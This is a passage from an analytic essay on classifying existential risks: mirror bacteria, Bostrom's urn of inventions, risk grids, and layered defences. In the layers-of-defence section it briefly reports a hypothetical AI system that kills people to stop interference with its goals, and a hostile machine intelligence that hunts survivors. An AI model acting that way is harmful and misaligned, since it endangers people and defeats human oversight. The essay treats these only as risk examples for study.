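Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the 38, told IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. The Singapore researchers call many of the claims extrapolations. Some claims, such as that mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones, cannot be confirmed without making the organism, which everybody wants to avoid. This makes it hard to estimate the probability of harm.

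Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, thinks that public accounts can claim more than the science supports. In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), he argues for a few clear and narrow prohibitions rather than a broad framework that tries to anticipate every danger. Scientists have not agreed where a prohibition on mirror-life research should begin. Mirror molecules that cannot reproduce are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, and doctors already give dialysis patients a drug built almost entirely from "right-handed" amino acids. A prohibition that began too early in the research would stop medicines like this one, but one that began too late might leave researchers only a short step from making mirror bacteria.

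The timing is also uncertain. The Think Global Health article gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The Singapore researchers suspect that less time is left than people first believed. They cite progress with synthetic cells and a suggestion by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that a sufficiently powerful AI model could speed up the work considerably.

#### The response up to late 2026

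The authors wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells to continue, but they wanted nobody to create mirror bacteria, according to a presentation at the National Academies in the United States. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference on mirror life, and meetings followed in Manchester and, in September 2026, in Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international group to recommend policies for preventing mirror life.

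Official bodies have warned about mirror life, but there is no binding global ban. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief that Ireland dates to March 2026, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It calls for governments to agree on red lines well before such life becomes feasible. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee wants a worldwide moratorium.

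The strictest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), which forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It does not prohibit privately funded work, though the government says it will look into further rules.

The policy also tries a different way of classifying research. According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, earlier American rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of research. The policy names seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. It prohibits funding for work that aims at any of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the harm to society could be serious.

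A list of outcomes can cover an organism that does not yet exist, which a list of known pathogens cannot, but mirror bacteria fit the policy's outcomes poorly. The first outcome is "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent, which suggests that somebody already has the agent, whereas a mirror bacterium would be a new organism. The policy covers its creation because the drafters added a footnote to the first outcome that names mirror organisms. Classifying by outcome gave them a sensible place for the new danger, but they had to learn of it from the 38 scientists and others who had already raised the alarm.

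#### Did the danger already have a place?

In 2002 Bostrom ranked genetically engineered biological agents fifth among his Bangs. Read broadly, that category could include mirror bacteria, but the entry discusses viruses. Bostrom worries that a terrorist might design one that kills slowly and spreads widely, and he describes Australian researchers who accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. Research guided by this entry would have focused on how to stop viruses from becoming more deadly. But the threat from a mirror bacterium comes from a general mismatch between its molecules and those of other life, and it extends to crops and forests.

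The catch-all does not obviously fit mirror bacteria either. Ireland dates the first warnings against making them to 1992, ten years before Bostrom's list. If the people who gave those warnings had already worked out how the bacteria would cause harm, the danger was neglected rather than unforeseen, and the catch-all does not cover it.

Mirror bacteria could fit in several places in Ord's table, as an engineered pandemic, environmental damage or an unforeseen risk. They are most like an item that Ord put under "other" risks, microbes that a spacecraft might bring back from another planet, because both would be organisms that life on Earth had never been exposed to. Those microbes have no row of their own in the table, and a reader who looked up "engineered pandemics" would not find them.

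According to Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the search began when someone in the biosecurity group of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began funding biosecurity research, including work on this question, by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ireland notes that projects to create mirror life were still receiving public money from the European Union, the United States or China that year.

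This is the best evidence from the mirror bacteria case that a category can help. A funder has a biosecurity group because it regards dangerous biology as a category worth money and staff. Members of such a group have a reason to pursue an odd suggestion that a chemist might find amusing and then forget. The category probably did not produce the idea, which had been around since 1992, and Ornes does not report what prompted the suggestion. The warning seems to have gone unchecked for 27 years because it was nobody's job to check it. Even once somebody had that job, finding the answer required immunologists, ecologists and the people who were trying to build mirror bacteria.

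### The danger at the top of the list

A danger can also rank high on a list and then fail to arrive. Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among his Bangs, ahead of nuclear war. The engineer Eric Drexler had described the danger of self-copying machines in 1986. Bostrom argued that such machines would be easier to build than a defence against them, and that governments would struggle to control a technology that needed neither rare materials nor large factories.

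Nanotechnology's standing among existential risks has fallen since. In 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong gave it a 0.01 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, the same as synthetic biology and twice their figure for nuclear war. In 2020 Ord made it one of five dangers that share his 2 per cent for "other" risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review has a paragraph on mirror bacteria but only one sentence on nanotechnology, which it calls "atomically precise manufacturing" and uses as an example of a technology that people have theorised about but not developed.

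ÓhÉigeartaigh does not argue that the machines are impossible, and Bostrom set no date for them, so the lack of a disaster by 2025 does not refute him. The main change is that other technologies came first. A ranking of future dangers depends heavily on guesses about the order in which inventions will arrive, and readers cannot see those guesses in a list that shows only the final ranking.

Bostrom's entry may have been more useful than its fate suggests. It describes something the size of a bacterium that copies itself, feeds on organic matter and meets no effective defence. Except for its material, this is close to a mirror bacterium. One precaution he mentions is to avoid self-replication altogether, and the 38 scientists drew the same line between useful mirror molecules and mirror organisms. Someone who had filed the danger under "self-copying things without natural enemies", rather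 than under the name of a technology, might have noticed the connection in 2002, though there is no sign that anybody did.

It is too early to tell whether mirror bacteria will come to be ranked lower among existential risks, as nanotechnology was. It may never become clear whether the warning about them was right, because if governments and scientists prevent mirror life from being created, no disaster will occur either way.

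| Danger | Possible or conceivable | Recognised | Existing category | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Weapons from 1945; large arsenals from the 1950s | 1982–1983 | Nuclear war | Work on atmospheric chemistry, then models made for volcanic eruptions |
| Mirror bacteria | Conceivable by 1992; not yet possible | First warnings in 1992; detailed case in 2024 | Engineered disease, but only loosely | A question in a funder's biosecurity group, then a study by specialists from many fields |
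| Misuse of nanotechnology | Conceivable by 1986; not yet possible | 1986, but less prominent since 2002 | Its own entry, first among the Bangs | Reasoning about machines that nobody has built |

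## The Vulnerable World Hypothesis: sorting technologies that do not exist yet

A list that names each technology separately can hide resemblances such as the one between mirror bacteria and self-copying machines. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) proposes sorting inventions into types by how they would endanger civilisation. In principle, these types can apply even to inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

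### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and he credits luck rather than wise policy.

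Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's scenario, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. Eventually people would have started destroying cities, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

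The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which he thinks describes the present world, has three features:

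- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Most care a good deal about their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

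"Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or anything at least as bad. Most such disasters would be global catastrophes rather than existential ones. Bostrom chose this lower threshold because people might accept drastic measures to prevent a disaster well short of extinction.

### Four types of vulnerability

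In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilisation with it. Bostrom's example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Suppose two billion people could build such a bomb, one in a million of them did, and each bomb killed a million people. The 2,000 bombs would kill 2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, without any coordination between the bombers. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still qualify. If a team of five needed a year to make a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a germ that killed billions, one team would be enough to devastate civilisation.

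The other types require only ordinary motives. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which striking first is safe. In the real Cold War, submarines were so hard to find that each side could expect to retaliate after an attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have feared that the other was about to strike, and might have struck first out of fear alone.

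In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined effect is devastating. As an example, Bostrom imagines a worse form of global warming, in which the climate is several times as sensitive to greenhouse gases and the Earth warms by 15 or 20 degrees rather than about 3.

Finally, in Type-0 cases, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people accidentally devastate civilisation by using it. American scientists expected the 1954 bomb test Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. If the physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere in 1945 had made a mistake of that kind, life on Earth might have ended.

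Bostrom nevertheless considers the 1945 case an imperfect example of Type-0. If the calculations had shown a 1 per cent risk, the Americans might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and the case would then be Type-2a. He reserves Type-0 for cases in which even well-coordinated key actors would have proceeded, because they wrongly believed that doing so would do more good than harm. His cleaner example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself.

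### Placing an invention without its physics

These definitions amount to a few questions about people, which someone can answer without knowing how an invention works:

1. Would people see the danger before they used the invention? If not, and if even well-coordinated people would go ahead, it is Type-0.
2. If they would see it, who could use the invention? If so many individuals or small groups could use it that the few with apocalyptic motives would be enough to cause devastation, it is Type-1.
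3. If the danger comes from people with ordinary motives, what would they gain? If a few powerful actors would profit from a devastating act, it is Type-2a. If a great many people would each profit from doing slight damage, it is Type-2b.

Suppose a future device, of a kind not yet known, lets one country disable another's weapons without warning. If two hostile countries had such devices, each would be tempted to use theirs first. If the war that followed would be devastating, the device is Type-2a, and we can classify it this way without knowing whether it uses lasers or software.

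Mirror bacteria are harder to classify because their type can change as people learn more. They looked like Type-0 when well-meaning scientists were trying to make them without understanding the risk. Now that the risk is public, a well-coordinated world would refrain from making them. If the methods later became cheap and simple, mirror bacteria could become Type-1, since a single malicious group might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

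### What the types add to a catch-all

Unlike an entry such as "something unforeseen", Bostrom's types give a reason to prefer one precaution to another, because a measure that works against one type can be useless against another.

| Type | Changing people's motives | Policing individuals | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Little help | The main remedy | Needed if some states refuse to police |
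| Type-2a | Could help a lot, since few actors are involved | Unclear, and could make conflict worse | The main remedy |
| Type-2b | Helps in a narrow range of cases | Often unnecessary if the harm is slow and visible | Makes every state do its share |
| Type-0 | No direct help, since nobody intends harm | No direct help | Little help, since coordinated actors would proceed anyway |

The last row follows from Bostrom's definition of Type-0. The first entry in the table is less obvious, because it might seem that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would halve the Type-1 risk. Bostrom thinks a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent is more plausible, because nobody knows how many such people a new technology would require. It might take one, a hundred or a hundred thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. On that assumption, if N people have such motives,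 the risk is proportional to the logarithm of N, and halving N reduces it by the fraction

log 2 / log N

This is 10 per cent if N is a thousand and 5 per cent if N is a million.

A similar calculation applies to Type-2b. Suppose half the world would do the damage for a gain of 1 per cent of their income. If people became altruistic enough to refuse any gain below 2 per cent, this would prevent disaster only from inventions that offer a gain between 1 and 2 per cent.

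The typology is much less useful for finding dangers. Even with it, the committee of 1930 would have had no reason to look at uranium. The committee could have asked what would happen if some new weapon gave an advantage to whoever struck first, and might have recommended better ways of settling disputes between great powers. That would have been good advice, though many people who had lived through the First World War were already giving it.

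Type-0 comes closest to the risks that lists miss, but it is also the least informative type. Bostrom's one clue to where such risks may lie is that the danger is greater when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates unprecedented conditions. The first nuclear test fits that description, as would a mirror bacterium, but so do many harmless experiments.

### Why the urn gives no probability

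Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Unlike Ord, he gives no numerical estimate, and one can't be calculated from the urn because nobody knows how many balls it holds or how many are black.

The record of past inventions is a weaker guide to future ones than one might expect. Suppose people have drawn a million balls at random and none was black. If more than three balls in a million were black, the chance of drawing none would have been below 5 per cent, so the true share is probably lower. But a share of one in a million fits the record well, and at that share, ten million more draws over the next century would almost certainly include a black ball.

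The record may also mislead because only survivors can study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would leave nobody to observe them. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that nobody could find such an event in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record. The dispute matters less for the vulnerable world hypothesis than for extinction. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave billions of people to remember it, so the absence of one is evidence, though still weak for the reason given above.

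Another difficulty is that inventors do not draw from the urn at random. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) discusses ice-nine, a fictional form of water that would freeze the oceans. He argues that we cannot rule out such a substance just because it has not already formed by chance and killed everyone. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance would have tried only a minute fraction of them, but someone who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous ones.

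Nielsen also sketches a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium, each grain under a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one person might be able to set the land alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it works, the inhabitants could not have learned of the danger from their long history without fires.

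Nielsen concludes that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense. The invention of a cheap way to destroy the world would not show that disaster had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis also covers all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could examine. He thinks people can still judge how plausible it is from cases such as nuclear weapons, which seemed absurd to some experts until they worked.

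### Policing and world government

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic, and says it would mean permanent stagnation, which he classifies as a kind of existential catastrophe. He also expects little from changing people's motives. The remaining options are preventive policing reliable enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

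As an extreme example of policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software would look for suspicious activity and alert officers, who could question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Waiting until a black ball appears might be too late. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to kill millions, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He says the hypothesis gives governments a reason to do this, but he does not conclude that they should, because his paper leaves out most of the arguments against it. In his view, the strength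 of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Nobody can estimate that probability, so it is hard to say how much the reason should count.

The obvious objection is that whoever controlled such a system might never lose power. Bostrom's 2002 list included a repressive global regime among the Shrieks, so his remedy for one danger could bring about another. The low threshold for "devastation" strengthens the objection. Suppose the system would prevent a 10 per cent chance of devastation, but only one such disaster in ten would be beyond recovery. It would then prevent 1 percentage point of existential risk, and someone who cared only about existential risk would not accept a 2 per cent risk of permanent tyranny in exchange. The system would be easier to justify if the black balls threatened extinction.

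Bostrom replies that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one built in a panic, and that its designers could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the data. Nielsen regards the Panopticon as an extreme solution but asks, without proposing a design, whether surveillance could come with strong guarantees of liberty. He is encouraged that large technology companies seem to have done much less harm than the East German secret police, even though they know more about their users than the secret police knew about most citizens. The comparison is limited because, as he notes, these companies have no power of life and death over their users.

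In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković also objects that heavier surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, because he thinks totalitarian rule drives some of its victims and followers to want to destroy the world. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. If Bostrom's logarithmic assumption is right, even doubling the number of people who want to destroy the world would raise the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. But the same calculation limits the value of Ćirković's proposal to deradicalise them, which he defends partly as a way to buy time.

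### Looking into the urn

Ćirković also objects that the urn makes invention look random. Technologies build on one another, so he proposes first mapping the possible ones as a branching "tech tree", like those in strategy games. Researchers could then identify the black balls and avoid developing them. He compares the task to repairing a car, which seems hopeless to an owner facing thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows roughly how they fit together. Existing tools for the mapping include expert surveys, patent analysis, and "exploratory engineering", which works out what known physics would allow people to build.

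Bostrom had already accepted part of this criticism. He suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give clues to their colour, and that strings tie some of them together, so that several come out at once. His principle of differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, requires such clues. For instance, he advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers because it could make bombs easier to build.

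Critics might say that the space of technologies is too large to map. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on them, citing confident predictions that proved wrong, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. But a few famous mistakes do not show that mapping is feasible, and we have no other civilisation's technology to compare with ours. A map is likely to be most reliable close to existing technology.

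The colours on the map would also change because, as Nielsen points out, a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it. Fire is less dangerous where there are fire brigades and fire-resistant materials, and so is a germ among people whose immune systems recognise it. Mapmakers would therefore have to predict which protections would exist when each invention arrived.

A good map could also help people who wanted a black ball. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb. Taylor refused to describe it, but the physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. The design still required plutonium, which is hard to make and controlled by governments.

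## Sorting by what fails: critical systems and layers of defence

Bostrom's types sort inventions by who would use them and why. Another approach describes the disaster itself, whatever its cause. Humanity depends on a limited number of systems, such as the food supply, and any danger to everyone, known or unknown, has to break at least one of them despite people's efforts to stop it. Two classifications develop this idea, one by separating the parts of a catastrophe and the other by separating the defences it must overcome.

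### Three parts of a catastrophe

Avin and colleagues describe every scenario by a critical system, a mechanism of global spread, and a failure of prevention or mitigation. They call a system critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They treat spread separately because a local failure, such as one region's bad harvest, falls far short of a global catastrophe.

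| Part | Headings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological, sociotechnological | The carbon cycle; the food and health systems |
| Global spread | Natural global scale, anthropogenic networks, replicators | Dust in the air; airports and the internet; viruses, computer worms and ideologies |
| Failure of prevention or mitigation | Individual, interpersonal, institutional, beyond institutional | Short-term thinking; a regulator that also has to promote the industry it supervises; conflicts between states |

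The critical systems form a hierarchy. People cannot live at all without working cells and organs, while higher-level systems such as food and health care keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45 systems on the list.

For example, in an asteroid impact, mitigation fails because nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid. The impact throws up dust that spreads around the world through the air. The dust blocks sunlight for so long that the food system, the critical system in this case, fails beyond repair. People could do little about the dust, but engineers could work on deflection beforehand, and others on producing food without sunlight.

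Some threats spread in more than one way. A virus that infected several species of fish could copy itself and also drift on ocean currents. A computer worm also copies itself, but it travels through digital networks and could shut down power plants and mines within hours.

The third part separates cases that the first two would group together. One pandemic might begin because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a laboratory accidentally released a germ. Both diseases could attack the same organs and spread through the same airports, but preventing them takes different measures. Avin and colleagues left this part out of their published grid because it would split each scenario into many smaller ones.

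### Eight scenarios in one grid

The published grid matches critical systems with mechanisms of spread. Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios in it: an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and a "termination shock", the rapid warming that would follow if people cooled the planet artificially and then stopped.

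Three of the eight, the asteroid, the eruption and the nuclear war, threaten the food system by reducing sunlight. According to *What could go wrong?*, a review of published lists of catastrophes, the grid shows that the food system is especially vulnerable. Avin and colleagues made a second grid for six countermeasures. Asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament each help against one of the three threats, but producing food without sunlight helps against all three. They conclude that this countermeasure may deserve more attention than people first thought.

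They also warn that a measure is not a priority merely because it helps against several risks, since its value depends on how probable those risks are, how effective it is and how much it costs. On Ord's estimates, asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war together have about a 0.11 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and nuclear war accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that. If all of this risk came from lost sunlight and a food programme halved it, about nine tenths of the benefit would come from reducing the risk from nuclear war, so the programme would be almost as valuable if it addressed nuclear war alone.

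Such estimates cannot come from the grid itself. Its systems overlap, as ocean acidity does with the carbon and water cycles, and a single nuclear war could damage several of them. Adding up a probability for each cell would therefore count the same war more than once.

Avin and colleagues also want the grid to index the experts needed for each scenario. This could save time when a new danger emerges. Assessing the threat from mirror bacteria, for example, required immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease, and a list of the systems at risk would have shown that all three were needed.

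### Searching the empty cells

Another use of the grid is to look for dangers that nobody has named. Unlike a list of known threats, a grid can show what might be missing, because it has a cell for every combination of its headings, including those that no known threat fits. The broad headings alone give 7 × 3 × 4, or 84, combinations of system, spread and failure.

For example, none of the eight scenarios obviously combines sunlight with something that copies itself. A researcher who noticed this could ask biologists and engineers whether any organism or machine might multiply until it dimmed the Sun. They might conclude that nothing could grow fast enough, or find a mechanism worth studying. The cell could be empty because the combination is impossible, because nobody has thought of it, or because eight scenarios are too few to fill the grid.

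It is unclear whether this kind of search has ever found a new threat. A note to the 2024 reprint of the paper by Avin and colleagues says the paper provided a framework for much of the research at their Cambridge centre, but mentions no such discovery. The researchers chose the eight scenarios partly for being familiar, so none of them could have been a new threat.

Dangers that people discovered by other means suggest that the grid's empty cells are an unreliable guide. In 1975 the grid would have prompted someone to ask whether a nuclear war could harm the food supply through the atmosphere. But the US National Academy of Sciences was already studying the atmosphere that year, and it missed nuclear winter because it left out smoke. The cell for mirror bacteria would not have been empty, because ordinary pathogens also harm people's bodies and spread by copying themselves.

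The headings also depend on what people know. A list of critical systems from 1900 could not have included the ozone layer, which physicists discovered in 1913. Avin and colleagues accept that even a complete search of their grid would not rule out "black swans", or extreme surprises, though they expect it to help people better understand the threats they face.

### How a danger gets past each layer

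Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that human extinction would be unprecedented, but that unprecedented events are common and almost none of them threaten extinction. They attribute this to three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. People tend to abandon activities that harm them, they cooperate to contain a disaster once it starts, and they live in so many places that some are likely to survive. The classification lists the ways a danger could defeat each layer.

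| Layer | Class | How the danger gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Natural | Nobody causes it | An asteroid |
| | Unseen | A few people cause it without knowing | A physics experiment with an unexpected result |
| | Accident | A few people know of the danger but do not intend it | An engineered germ escapes |
| | Malicious | A few people intend the harm | Terrorists release a virus |
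| | Latent | Many people cause it without knowing | Widespread use of a harmful material |
| | Commons | Many people know but fail to stop together | Global warming |
| | Conflict | Many people intend the harm, usually as a means to something else | War |
| Response | Large | The damage is global from the start | An asteroid |
| | Leverage | The damage grows in a few big steps | An order to launch missiles |
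| | Cascading | The damage grows in many smaller steps | An epidemic |
| Resilience | Ubiquity | It reaches everywhere people could live | A deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere |
| | Vector | People carry it wherever they go | A disease with a long incubation period |
| | Agency | Someone tries to reach every survivor | A hostile machine intelligence |
| | Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Years without harvests |
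| | Capability | Society loses an ability it needs to last | A collapse without recovery |

The virus released by terrorists, for instance, gets the labels malicious, cascading and vector.

Unforeseen harms mostly belong under "unseen" or "latent", depending on how many people cause them. An unseen risk usually comes from a new kind of activity, such as using an unprecedented technology. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that climate change could still be a latent risk if the climate turns out to be much more sensitive than expected and emissions set off a catastrophic shift.

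Both labels depend on what the people causing the harm know, so they don't correspond exactly to whether a risk was foreseen. A natural hazard that no scientist has discovered is classed as "natural". If a terrorist group secretly invented a new kind of weapon, an attack with it would be "malicious", although it would surprise everyone else. Conversely, the paper's example of an unseen risk is an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals, a danger that Bostrom and others had already described.

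For unseen and latent risks, the paper recommends better risk management at institutions that do potentially dangerous work, and regular searches for new hazards. Warnings also have to reach someone who can act on them. These measures could help before anyone knows what the danger is, but they are much less specific than those for accidents, where engineers can study a known failure and design a system that fails safely.

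### Multiplying through the layers

The three layers correspond to the three factors in the formula for the probability of extinction,

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. Take an invented disease for which c is 0.2, g is 0.25 and e is 0.04, so that p is 0.002, or 1 in 500. Halving any of the three would halve p.

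Two measures that lower different factors by the same absolute amount can have different effects on p. Taking 0.02 off c lowers it from 0.2 to 0.18 and reduces p by a tenth, while taking 0.02 off e halves p.

The formula also gives a reason to spread a large budget across the layers. Suppose that in each layer the first halving costs 10 million dollars and the second costs 20 million. Spending 30 million on prevention alone pays for two halvings and cuts p to a quarter, while dividing it equally among the three layers pays for three and cuts p to an eighth. A budget of 10 million pays for only one halving, so it has to go to a single layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore expect defence in depth to be best only when the budget is large.

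The three factors can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because g and e already take the earlier steps as given. The halving rule, however, also assumes that a measure changes only one factor. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might violate this assumption by slowing down research on a treatment. If they halved g for the invented disease but raised e from 0.04 to 0.06, p would fall by only a quarter, to 0.0015. If they halved g but doubled e, p would not change.

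Prevention can also leave the risk of extinction unchanged if it stops only the mild cases. Suppose half of the possible outbreaks come from mild germs that could never kill everyone, and half from severe germs that could. A safety rule that stopped only the mild outbreaks would halve c, but the remaining outbreaks would be twice as likely, on average, to cause extinction. So g × e would double from 0.01 to 0.02, and p would still be 0.002.

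Defences can also fail together. One of the paper's examples is a power-cut plan stored only on computers. Another is the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes there that they could not use the taxi routes that normally kept them away from planes taking off. Similarly, a global catastrophe that humanity could survive might weaken its defences enough for a second catastrophe to destroy it. Separate estimates for each danger would leave out this risk.

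### Preparing for a danger nobody has described

Prevention usually requires knowing what to prevent. Response requires less knowledge, since doctors can notice that people are dying and isolate the sick before anyone has identified the germ. Health planners prepare for "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease. Resilience requires the least, because stored food can feed people whatever has ruined the harvest.

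The formula helps to explain why this matters for unforeseen risks. Nobody can estimate c, g or e for a danger that nobody has described, but halving e halves p whatever c and g are. A planner therefore does not need to know how likely the danger is to start or spread, only to have some idea of how many unforeseen dangers a measure would work against. If shelters would halve e for dangers that make up 40 per cent of the unforeseen extinction risk, and do nothing about the rest, they would reduce the total by 20 per cent.

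The 40 per cent is invented, and any real figure would also be a guess. But the classes under "resilience" make it easier to guess by dividing the question into a few cases. An isolated, self-sufficient shelter could protect people from a disease that other people carry, and from a temporary loss of harvests. It would do little against a toxin that reached everywhere, or an enemy searching for survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that settlements on other planets might eventually protect against dangers to the whole Earth, though they note that some scholars think expansion into space would create other risks.

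Even where shelters would work, new ones may add little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Nick Beckstead's argument that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection. The value of another shelter therefore depends largely on how often its occupants would survive a catastrophe that killed all those people.

### The all-hazards approach

Emergency planners often prepare for several kinds of disaster at once, because different disasters call for similar help. They call this an all-hazards approach. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 report by Rumtin Sepasspour for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applies it to global catastrophes. Sepasspour had worked on policy in the Australian prime minister's department and co-founded Global Shield, an organisation that promotes this approach.

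The report divides the policies into two types. Overarching policies deal with global catastrophic risk as a whole, for example through a national risk assessment, a warning system or a recovery plan. Cross-cutting policies belong to an existing field, such as health, foreign affairs or infrastructure, that could affect, or be affected by, several catastrophes. A ministry planning a new electricity network, for instance, could consider cyber attacks and war damage together rather than leave each to a different department.

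Different threats can also share causes. *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (Sepasspour, 2023) traces them to common drivers such as geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise want researchers to study "risk factors", conditions that weaken many defences without causing extinction themselves. Regional wars, for example, make governments less willing to cooperate on other problems. Reducing such conflicts could help against weapons not yet invented.

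Some of these drivers also strengthen humanity's defences, so reducing them could do harm. Economic growth pays for hospitals and food reserves, and technology may make it possible to deflect an asteroid. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar point about global coordination, which helps people respond together but can increase the chance of widespread failures if it makes countries more dependent on each other.

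Sepasspour's main argument is that preparing for several risks together is more efficient and effective. This would be true even if people already knew every danger. Preparing this way can also protect against unforeseen dangers, but planners could lose that benefit by designing their measures around familiar threats. *What could go wrong?* describes Sepasspour's review of 31 books and 7 reports, in which eight risks came up most often: AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. A plan that works against all eight would probably work better against a ninth than a plan for only one, but how much better depends on how closely the ninth resembles the others.

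Plans for general resilience can be much narrower in practice. Boyd and Wilson (2025) examined a draft briefing by New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on long-term resilience to hazards. They praise its emphasis on looking ahead but find that it concentrates on familiar local natural hazards and excludes global catastrophic risk. They want the government to add large-scale conflict, including nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions with global effects, and engineered pandemics. Their remedy is partly a longer list of hazards, which suggests that an all-hazards plan still needs a good classification to show planners what to include.

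### What general preparation cannot do

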